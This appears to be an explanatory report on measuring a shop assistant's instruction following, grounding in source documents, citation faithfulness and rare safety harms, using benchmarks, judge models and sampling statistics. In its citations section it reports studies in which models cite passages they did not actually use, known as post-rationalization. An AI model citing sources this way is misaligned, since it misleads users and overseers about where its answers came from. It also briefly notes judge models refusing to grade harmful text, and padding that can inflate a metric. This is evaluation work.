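The ComplexIF benchmark has 1,245 tasks of this kind that code can check, each with one to three instructions spread over a conversation. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model could solve within eight attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, following every instruction on 48.4% of the tasks, and the 14 models averaged 25.1%. The average fell from 33.4% on tasks with one instruction to 12.5% on tasks with three. Models released since may do better. Many of the instructions were also unusual, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text. The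 shop's instructions are more like the ordinary requirements in the other half of the benchmark, and the models met about nine in ten of those.

These results suggest that the shop should keep its list of instructions short. Adding a rule to the prompt in response to a low score can make the answers worse. Commey added generic rules to the prompts of two small models and tested whether their answers contained the required content and citations. In the worst case, the number of passing answers fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Larger models may be less affected, but the shop should rerun its offline tests whenever it adds a rule.

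### When the customer wants something else

Suppose the customer writes, "Please explain every step of the returns process in detail." The shop limits replies to 60 words, so the assistant may not be able to satisfy both. A rubric that covers only the customer's message would fail a 55-word reply, and one that covers only the shop's instructions would fail a 200-word reply. The operator's instructions, which go in the *system prompt*, usually take priority over the user's.

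A judge can apply this principle only if it sees both the developer's instructions and the user's prompt. One of Google's agent metrics generates its criteria from both. The shop still has to decide which of its own rules customers can't override. It would probably want the assistant to reply in Spanish if a customer asks, but not to give out a staff discount code on request.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between operators and users, some of them in retail. Compliance with the operator's instructions averaged 84.6%. It was lowest for rules about which tools a model may use, which is a concern for a shop whose assistant can issue refunds. Many of the test messages directly asked the model to break a rule, which ordinary customers rarely do. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over format,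 wording and style. Some tended to follow the system prompt and some the user, while for others it made no difference where an instruction came from.

Instructions can also change during a conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists four skills this requires: keeping a standing instruction, applying a conditional one only when its condition holds, combining a general instruction with one for a single reply, and dropping an instruction that the user has replaced. If a customer asks for Spanish in her first message and English in her sixth, a judge that sees only the seventh exchange can't check whether the reply is in the right language, so the shop should give the judge the whole conversation.

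Models don't seem to forget instructions much in short conversations. Xu and colleagues found no decline in instruction following between four and ten user turns, and models followed instructions from the first message as often as those from the last. They cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over conversations of 50 turns, especially when users kept adding instructions. Most support conversations are probably too short for this decline to matter much, but it could affect an assistant that works with the same person all day.

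### How well do judges detect broken instructions?

The judges in RubricEval decided whether a response met a single criterion. Pan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that weren't, so guessing would give 50%. The best judges scored about 90% on the easier cases. On the harder ones, scores ranged from 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 85% for OpenAI's o3. But o3 was one of the two models that settled the labels for the harder cases, which probably helped its score. The labels matched human reviewers' decisions in 85% of a sample of 160. Even the easier cases were harder than normal traffic, because the researchers had discarded every criterion on which four judges initially agreed.

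Overall accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. In MCJudgeBench, the responses fully met 555 of the 653 instructions, so a judge that passed everything would have been right 85% of the time. The most accurate real judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 86% of the time, but it was more useful than that small difference suggests because it caught some of the violations. Most of the shop's replies are good too, so a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether the judge would catch the 60-day reply.

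Verdicts can also vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with some randomness and with reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 5% of the instructions and GPT-5.2 on 15%. In ComplexIF, switching to a different judge moved a model's score by 7.1 percentage points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the models.

The most practical improvement in these studies is to check one criterion at a time. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain its reasoning before each verdict, its balanced accuracy was 82% with a separate call for each criterion and 70% with a single call for the whole list. Checking the kettle rubric this way would take six calls instead of one, or five if the shop counted the words in code.

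## How is an answer checked against its source documents?

A grounding check compares an answer with the documents the model received, so it can't show whether the answer is true. Suppose the shop extended its return period to 45 days, but nobody updated the policy document that the assistant retrieves. A reply that refuses the kettle customer's return after 41 days would now be wrong, but a judge would still pass it because the old document supports the refusal.

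An answer can also be true but unsupported by the source documents. If the kettle were faulty, the assistant might mention that the customer still has legal rights after the 30 days. This would be correct in many countries, but a strict judge would fail the sentence if the returns policy didn't mention those rights. People don't always count such additions as errors. *FaithBench* (2025), a collection of model-written summaries with human labels, has a "benign" label for additions that the source doesn't support but readers would accept, and a "questionable" label for borderline cases.

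Models that are good at answering from a document can be poor at answering factual questions from memory, and vice versa. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on both tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% from a document and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% from a document and 57.1% from memory.

The shop needs someone to keep the policy document up to date, because the grounding score will be just as high when the document is wrong.

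### From an answer to a list of labels

A typical check splits the answer into sentences or single claims, finds the relevant passage for each, labels each one, and combines the labels into a score. Google's grounding metric labels a sentence "supported" if the documents establish it, "contradictory" if they show it to be false, and "unsupported" if they do neither. A fourth label covers sentences that need no support, such as greetings, questions and opinions. The judge gives a reason for each label and quotes the passage behind each "supported" or "contradictory" one, so a reviewer can check it quickly.

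The table shows how these labels apply to the reply that promised the kettle customer 60 days, assuming the policy doesn't mention post or the size of refunds.

| Claim in the 60-day reply | What the judge can find | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can return the kettle | A 30-day limit, and a purchase 41 days ago | Contradictory |
| The shop accepts returns for 60 days | A 30-day limit | Contradictory |
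| She can send it by post | Nothing about post | Unsupported |
| The shop will refund her in full | Nothing about the size of refunds | Unsupported |
| The assistant can pass her to a colleague | Not a claim about the policy | Needs no support |

A judge is much more likely to notice a problem when it checks an answer sentence by sentence. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven prompts with each of three judges on about 400 human-labelled answers. GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded answers when the prompt asked for one verdict on the whole answer, but 32% when it asked for one of four labels for each sentence. The sentence-level prompt also made GPT-4o wrongly fail more of the grounded answers, 17% instead of 1%.

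Splitting an answer can remove information that the judge needs. If the assistant writes "We can't take it back", a judge given only this sentence and the policy can't determine what "it" refers to. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe the same problem with citations attached to a single word, such as "novel", where it is unclear what the citation is meant to prove. A model can rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, but this requires another call and may introduce a mistake.

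Sentences that join two facts cause a different error. "Returns are free within 30 days" states both a cost and a time limit. If the policy gives the 30 days but doesn't mention cost, the sentence should fail, though a careless judge may match the number and pass it. Splitting the sentence into smaller claims reduces this risk, but a bad split can change the meaning, as when "You can return it if you have the receipt" becomes "You can return it".

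A checker that compares a claim with only the most relevant passages can miss an exception stated elsewhere. *Deepchecks* (2026), a paper about a commercial evaluation product, describes a system in which a small model picks out the factual statements and the software scores each one against the most relevant parts of the documents, which avoids reading a long document for every claim. But suppose section 2 of the shop's policy allows returns within 30 days for all items and section 9 excludes opened earphones. A checker that retrieved only section 2 would accept "You can return your opened earphones within 30 days". A judge that reads the whole policy is more likely to find the exception, although Jacovi and colleagues note that many specialised checkers can handle only short texts.

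Checking a number often requires a calculation. To confirm that the kettle's return period ended 11 days ago, the judge has to subtract the policy's 30 days from the 41 days in the customer's message. If the shop's software gives the judge only the policy, the judge may mark a correct sentence as unsupported. Jacovi and colleagues avoid this by having their judges check answers against the user's request as well as the document.

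Even careful labeling won't catch a condition that the assistant left out. If a customer asks about returning her opened earphones and the assistant replies, "Our return period is 30 days", the policy supports the whole reply, but the reply still misleads her. The shop needs a separate criterion for this, such as "mentions that customers can't return opened earphones". An adaptive rubric could include that criterion if the model that writes the rubric has the full policy.

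### One bad sentence in ten

The score depends heavily on how the labels are combined. Google's grounding metric gives 0 if any sentence is unsupported or contradictory. Otherwise, it gives the share of sentences that are supported or need no support. Those are the only four labels, so in the second case the share is always 100%. The score is therefore always 0 or 1, even though Google Cloud describes it as a range.

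Google also has a hallucination metric for agents, which uses two model calls instead of one. Its score is the share of sentences that are supported or need no support. A ten-sentence reply with one unsupported sentence scores 0 on the grounding metric and 0.9 on the hallucination metric.

The choice of metric also affects the daily average. Suppose the shop scores 1,000 replies of ten sentences each, and 100 of them contain one unsupported sentence. The average is 90% on the grounding metric and 99% on the hallucination metric. A manager who saw only the 99% might not realise that one reply in ten contained an unsupported sentence.

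Polite padding can raise the score on the hallucination metric, which is the share of sentences that are acceptable. The 60-day reply scores 33% because only one of its three sentences, the offer of a colleague, is acceptable. Adding "Thanks for getting in touch!" and "Have a lovely day!" would raise the score to 60% without correcting the false promise. Leaving out sentences that need no support would solve this, because the reply would then score zero with or without the pleasantries.

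Under the all-or-nothing rule, longer answers are more likely to fail. If 2% of sentences contain errors, and the errors are independent, about 6% of three-sentence answers and 18% of ten-sentence answers will fail. The judge's false alarms add up in the same way. A drop in the grounding score may therefore mean only that the assistant is writing longer replies.

Like an unweighted pass rate, both metrics treat every sentence as equally important. The all-or-nothing rule seems better for the shop, because one false sentence about a refund is enough to mislead a customer. Charting contradictions separately from unsupported statements would also help, since a statement that contradicts the policy is more likely to be a serious mistake.

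The hallucination metric has one more label, "disputed", for sentences that the documents both support and contradict. This could happen if the shop's search returned last year's policy, with a 60-day period, along with this year's. A disputed sentence lowers the score, but the fix is to remove the old policy from the search index. The grounding metric lacks this label, so its judge would have to choose one of the other four, and the cause would be harder to spot.

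### Large judges and small checkers

The checker can use an *entailment model* instead of a general-purpose judge. Researchers have long used these small classifiers, which estimate whether one text implies another. The checker gives the model the policy and a claim, and the model returns a score. Entailment models are fast and cheap to run, but they work best with short passages and claims that closely follow the wording of the source.

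Newer checkers specialise in the output of language models. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to generate realistic factual errors and trained small models on them to check every fact in a claim and to combine evidence from several sentences. Its best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. The saving is probably smaller today because large models have become much cheaper.

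Vectara, a company that sells document search and question answering, has its own checker, HHEM, which scores each answer from 0 to 1. Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Moving this threshold would change the measured error rate for the same answers. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a separate service that checks an answer against a list of facts, also with a threshold, which the customer sets.

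The accuracy of these checkers varies widely between datasets. *RAGognizer* (2026) compares several of them using AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a random ungrounded answer as more suspicious than a random grounded one (50% for guessing).

| Checker | Average over four datasets | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 74.9% | 63.1% |
| HHEM, open version | 67.5% | 71.7% |
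| DeBERTa, a general entailment model | 65.6% | 53.3% |

MiniCheck has the best average score of the three checkers but does worse than HHEM on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries with human labels. The general entailment model does little better than guessing on that set. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival detector, which had the highest average of all. Still, differences this large suggest that the shop should label a few hundred of its own answers and test the candidates on those, rather than choose a checker by its average score.

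Large general models aren't consistently accurate either. *HalluGuard* (2025) includes results for GPT-4o on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that MiniCheck's developers assembled from 11 datasets of human-labelled claims. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 75.9%, ranging from 59.6% to 86.5% across the datasets. The smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini averaged 74.0%, less than two points lower.

Model size also made little difference in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), whose detectors use the internal activity of an open model as it reads an answer. The researchers built detectors on seven models, the largest with 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. The best AUROC for each model on RAGTruth fell between 81.4% and 83.7%. But the answers in RAGTruth came from older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Current models probably make fewer obvious mistakes,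 so the detectors may do worse on their answers.

Labelled examples may improve the judge more than switching to a bigger model would. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge errors people have already marked in other models' answers about the same article. The judge's verdicts then agree with people's notably more often than those of earlier automated methods do. The method suits the shop because most of its questions concern one policy, so staff could label a few dozen past replies and put them in the judge's prompt. It would be hard to use for an assistant that answers questions about any document.

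The shop could also combine the two kinds of checker by having a small one screen all 20,000 answers and flag the suspicious ones for a large judge. Bad answers that the small checker didn't flag would never reach the judge, so the shop should also send the judge a random sample of the unflagged answers.

### Grounding benchmarks and their judges

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, tests the models that write the answers. Jacovi and colleagues published the first version, which has 1,719 prompts that people wrote for the benchmark. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (2,500 on average), a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. About half of the prompts are private, which makes it harder for developers to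 train their models on them.

A model could score well by giving vague answers. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". The document supports this reply, but the reply hardly helps the user. The judges therefore also decide whether an answer properly addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. This lowered the models' scores by one to five points. The shop's assistant would likewise get an excellent grounding score if it answered every question with "Please see our returns policy".

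The benchmark uses several judge models because models tend to favour their own answers. In the first version, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average. A judge fails an answer if it contains even one unsupported claim, and the final score is the average over the judges.

For the second version, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Developers have released several stronger models since.

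The change of judges seems to have made a big difference. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% on the older version, about 14 points above the model's score on the newer one. The preview may have differed from the final model, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

The new judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 answers with human labels. The published rates are enough to work out that 252 of the answers were grounded and 68 weren't, and how each judge did on each group.

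| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers it caught | 33 of 68 (49%) | 46 of 68 (68%) |
| Grounded answers it wrongly failed | 42 of 252 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 72% |

A judge that passed every answer would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either of these two judges. Cheng and colleagues chose them because they did better than the alternatives when grounded and ungrounded answers counted equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77% of the answers, close to the true 79%, but only because it wrongly failed about as many answers as it wrongly passed. More than half of the answers it failed were grounded. A company that knew how common each kind of error was could correct the pass rate, but it would still have trouble using the judge to find the ungrounded answers.

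The FACTS answers were long and based on long documents. The shop's judge checks a 35-word reply against a one-page policy, which is easier because errors are harder to miss in so little text. The FACTS results are more of a concern for companies that summarise contracts or medical reports.

Other benchmarks give very different figures. Vectara asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and scores the summaries with HHEM. When Vectara introduced this larger set in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%, and several other models that reason before answering were above 10%. Error rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. A May 2026 snapshot from CodingFleet lists 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

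Vectara sells HHEM, the checker behind this ranking, and the ranking depends on what HHEM counts as an error. A capable model may add a correct inference that isn't in the article, and a strict checker will count it as an error. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which uses a different judge on different articles, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an error rate of 6.65%. On the newer FACTS Grounding, the same model failed about 26% of the time. Anyone comparing grounding rates needs to know the task, the judge and the combining rule, because any of the three can affect the rate more than the choice of model does.

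### Citations that the model didn't use

Many assistants add citations so that users can check an answer. A judge can test whether the cited passage supports the sentence, but this doesn't show that the model took its answer from that passage. The model may have generated the answer from its training and then cited a passage that seemed to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. They call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and the model used the passage to generate it.

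Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model that Cohere designed to answer from documents, cites passages for their meaning. The model first answered questions from a set of passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a few words from an answer to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The added words gave no new evidence, so they shouldn't have affected citations based on meaning. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but hadn't been cited before.

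Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its sources.

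They also checked what the model would have cited without the added words, which Wallat and colleagues hadn't done. For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited before, the added words caused it to switch to citing them in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 3% on RAGTruth. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the two studies used different models and ways of counting. The control also revealed a flaw in the version of the test that adds words to passages the model has already cited for something else. The model cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of them before the change, so the high rate doesn't show that the added words had an effect. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for such passages may have the same problem.

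Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another weakness in the test. Once they have added the words, the passage does contain part of the claim, so a model that cites it may only be following its instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation was reasonable. They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse. This isn't surprising, because the training only rewarded correct answers, not correct citations.

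Because 30 days is a common return period, the shop's assistant may have picked up that figure in training and cite the policy without using it. Every citation would look correct until the shop changed the policy to 45 days and the assistant kept refusing returns after 30. A simple offline test is to change the period to 45 days in a copy of the policy and ask about the kettle again. The assistant should now accept the return after 41 days. Wallat and colleagues propose the same principle, that a model should change its statement or rely on other evidence if the relevant information in a cited document changes.

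An answer's citations can also all be correct while the fact the user asked for has none. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long a character in a novel was in a coma. The answer has citations for the word "novel" and for the book's title, but none for "three months", the length of the coma. A company that scored only the share of citations that were correct could give this answer full marks. The shop should check that the sentence with the return period has a citation before checking the others.

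### An audit of sourcing in live assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union led with the BBC, is the largest independent check of sourcing among these studies. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages, and professional journalists rated more than 3,000 answers. According to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, the criteria included accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context.

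AIB, an association of international broadcasters, reports in *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* that journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the assistants' answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. So about a quarter of the answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. EBU (2025) attributes Gemini's result largely to poor sourcing.

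The broadcasters are independent of the AI companies, but they compete with assistants for audiences and have an interest in how assistants credit their work. News is a difficult subject because the facts change quickly, so the 45% doesn't apply to a support assistant with one policy document. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU and BBC caution against comparing the two studies directly because their designs differed. The companies have replaced their models since 2025, so current rates may be lower.

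A companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists sourcing faults, including invented links, unverifiable claims about sources, and syndicated articles credited to the wrong publisher. Code can catch some of these, for example by checking that every link in a reply works and leads to a document in the trace. The shop would still need a judge to decide whether the linked page supports the sentence that cites it.

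## How is safety measured when harmful answers are rare?

If 2% of the shop's answers misstate the returns policy, a daily sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 such answers. Threats, dangerous instructions and other seriously harmful answers may be hundreds of times rarer, so most samples will contain none. To count them, the shop needs a different sampling method and a detector that raises very few false alarms.

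### Six policies and one score

A safety policy often starts as a general rule, such as "never help anyone to hurt people". Judges would interpret such a rule differently, so companies divide it into categories and define what each one forbids. Google Cloud lists six for its current safety metric: hate and harassment, sexual content, violence and gore, medical advice, dangerous content, and child sexual abuse and exploitation. The judge receives the prompt and the answer, and gives a score of 1 if the answer breaks at least one policy and 0 if it breaks none (in the metric's first version, 1 meant safe). The explanation lists the broken policies, so the shop can chart each category separately.

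A fault outside the categories doesn't affect the score. The first version of the metric covered personal data, but the current one doesn't. If the assistant gave one customer another customer's address, none of the six policies would clearly apply. A judge might also count a useful reply about fitting the cuff of a blood-pressure monitor as medical advice. The shop would need to add its own policy on personal data and check how the judge treats questions about health products.

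Some judges grade severity instead. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) rates replies to harmful requests using a judge prompt with a written policy and a scale from 0 to 5. A clear refusal scores 5, a refusal that leaks some useful details scores 3, step-by-step help scores 1, and an irrelevant or incoherent reply scores 0. The middle of the scale is useful because, according to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), specialised safety models may misjudge answers that combine a refusal with unsafe help. But the scale has no score for a helpful answer to a harmless question, and most of the shop's traffic is of that kind. For live answers, a yes-or-no verdict on each policy is easier to interpret.

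### Trained classifiers and judges that read the policy

A moderation classifier is a model trained on thousands of labeled examples of safe and unsafe text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier learns the rules from the labels rather than from the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

The alternative is a judge model that takes the written policy as input along with each answer. OpenAI released two open models for this, called gpt-oss-safeguard. The shop could add the rule "never give a customer's address to anyone else" and apply it the same day. Its staff could also read the model's reasoning when a verdict looked wrong.

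OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the judge had to apply several policies at once and got credit only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The 120b model succeeded 46.3% of the time, GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal tool 52.2%. These figures are low partly because a single mistake on any policy counts as a failure.

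OpenAI also reports F1 scores, which combine *sensitivity*, the share of harmful texts that a detector flags, with *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. The larger model scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of messages sent to a chatbot. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models.

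Classifiers do worse on rules they weren't trained for. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested general models and specialised safety models on 534 labelled examples. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. The specialised models did worse on average than a small general model of similar size, and Llama Guard 3 did poorly on answers that could damage a brand. But Granite 3 Guardian beat the small general model in four of the six categories it was designed for. One person wrote all the labels, which limits how far the results can be trusted. About half the examples in each set were bad, so the 0.96 doesn't show how GPT-4o would do on live traffic, where nearly every answer is harmless.

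Biskupski and Kleber also found that some general models, such as Llama 3.3, occasionally refused to grade harmful text. They had to drop OpenAI's o1 models because content filters blocked the inputs. In a monitor, these refusals would leave some of the worst answers without scores. The shop should send unscored answers to a person instead of leaving them out of the average.

Technical language causes further misses. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide "haircuts" in a valuation. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk. Hiding one could mislead investors, but a general classifier may not recognise this. The paper's own classifier, trained on financial, medical and legal examples, beat WildGuard, an established classifier, by up to 15.3% at classifying answers in those fields. It probably helped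 that the test and training examples came from the same collection.

Sensitivity can be low on realistic messages. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system for applying written policies without retraining, reports a sensitivity of 59% on ToxicChat and presents this as a strong result. Detectors may also get worse when the assistant changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's answers were less reliable on another's, in tests with deliberately hostile prompts. The shop should therefore retest its detector whenever it changes the assistant's model.

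### What an empty sample can show

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is harmful. The shop's assistant then gives about two harmful answers a day, and a random sample of 1,000 contains 0.1 on average. The chance that a sample contains none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

where *p* is the prevalence (the true share of harmful answers) and *n* is the sample size. On nine days out of ten, the dashboard would show no harmful answers, even with a perfect judge.

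A sample with no harmful answers does rule out high rates. If 0.3% of answers were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain none only about 5% of the time, so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers scored. But 0.3% of the shop's traffic is 60 answers a day, so there could still be anywhere from zero to 60 harmful answers a day.

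The limit falls slowly as the shop scores more answers. After 30 days with no harmful answers, it would have scored 30,000 and could put the rate below one in 10,000. To measure a rate of one in 10,000 to within 50% either way, the shop would need to find about 15 harmful answers. That would mean scoring about 150,000 answers over five months, during which the shop may change the assistant several times.

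### Two hundred false flags for two harmful answers

Running a detector on all 20,000 answers removes the sampling error. Suppose the detector catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it would catch 1.9 of the day's two harmful answers and raise about 200 false flags, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. One person would need almost seven hours to review all the flags at two minutes each.

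| False-alarm rate | False flags a day | Harmful answers caught a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 1.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.9 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 1.9 | 49% |

The flags also give a poor estimate of prevalence. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, express the share that a detector flags as

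flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

For the shop, this comes to 1.01%, about 100 times the true rate. Even if the detector missed every harmful answer, it would still flag 1% of answers. When harms are rare, the estimate therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the sensitivity.

Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if the shop knows the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. If the rate were exactly 1%, the shop would subtract 200 from 202 flags and get the right answer, two. But if the real rate were 0.99%, there would be 198 false alarms and 200 flags in total, so subtracting 200 would leave zero.

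Published false-alarm rates depend heavily on the test material. *Exstill* (2026) compares its own safety classifiers with four public ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of the harmless items, and the other three public models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives much lower rates on five sets of ordinary text, where Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.07% of the responses and ShieldGemma flagged 0.14%. Safety benchmarks probably include many harmless texts about sensitive subjects, which are easier to mistake for harmful ones.

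At a false-alarm rate of 0.07%, the shop would get 14 false flags a day. But a detector with few false alarms may miss more harm. Llama Guard 4 had the lowest false-alarm rate in *Exstill*, but its F1 score on English text was 13 to 15 points below that of the developers' larger classifier. The shop should measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic, where one answer in 10,000 is harmful and people can safely treat nearly every flag as a false alarm until they check it.

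### A second pass for the flagged answers

The shop can reduce the false flags with the same kind of two-stage screening it could use for grounding. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers tuned for high sensitivity, then has a model check the content they flag against the policy. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power in some launches.

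If the shop's second detector also caught 95% of the harmful answers it checked and cleared 95% of the false alarms, about 12 of the 202 answers flagged in the first pass would remain, two of them harmful. A person could read these in under half an hour. Google's safety metric takes 31 calls per answer, so using it as the second detector would take about 6,300 calls a day, instead of the 620,000 needed to check every answer.

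This assumes the two detectors make different mistakes. If both misread the same product names or jokes, the second pass will clear fewer false alarms. Asking a model to check its own work doesn't seem to help. When Biskupski and Kleber had models review their own first verdicts, nearly all combinations of model and prompt got worse, though GPT-4o's F1 score fell by only 0.01. A different model, or one with more information about the conversation, is a better choice.

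With two harmful answers a day and 95% sensitivity, the first pass would miss one about every ten days. A lower threshold would catch more harmful answers, but the second detector would have more answers to check.

### Estimating prevalence from a stratified sample

Flags help the shop find individual harmful answers. To estimate how many there are, it can take a stratified sample, as it did for warranty questions, but group the answers by the lightweight detector's scores.

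Over 30 days, the assistant gives 600,000 answers, of which 60 (one in 10,000) are harmful. Suppose the detector puts 54 of them in the riskiest 1%, a group of 6,000 answers. The shop scores half of that group and 27,000 of the other 594,000 answers. On average, it finds 27 harmful answers in the risky group, each counted as two. A simple random sample of the same size would contain only three on average, each counted as 20. If the judge makes no mistakes, this method reduces the typical error in the monthly estimate from about 34 harmful answers to about 13.

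Most of the remaining error comes from harmful answers that the detector rated as low-risk. The shop will usually find none of these in the large group. If it finds one, that answer counts as 22 harmful answers and raises the estimate by more than a third.

Dobi and colleagues use this approach at Pinterest to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break a policy. Each post's chance of selection depends on its number of views and a risk score from an existing safety model. A language model then labels the selected posts. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

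In a simulation, a severe loss of accuracy in the risk scores widened the margin of error by 63% but caused almost no bias. Relying too heavily on the scores was worse. Raising them to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few unlikely selections carried enormous weights.

The method still needs many labels. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each policy, enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the measured rate. The shop gives only 20,000 answers a day, so it could detect only much larger changes.

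People still have to check the labels. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. When the rate jumps, it reruns the labelling and has experts examine the posts that most influence the estimate, because false alarms often cause sudden increases. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports simulations in which random human audits kept the estimates valid even when the LLM judges were biased or shared the same mistakes.

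### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives one of the few public estimates of this kind. With advice from clinicians, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, then estimated how often those signs appeared in live traffic.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
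|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe what users wrote, not how often ChatGPT gave a harmful reply. The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one conversation is enough to count a user, and most of that person's other messages may be about something else. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is over a million people (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*).

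OpenAI called these its best current estimates, gave no margins of error, and warned that the figures could change materially as its methods improved. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and said it had to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases. The categories overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

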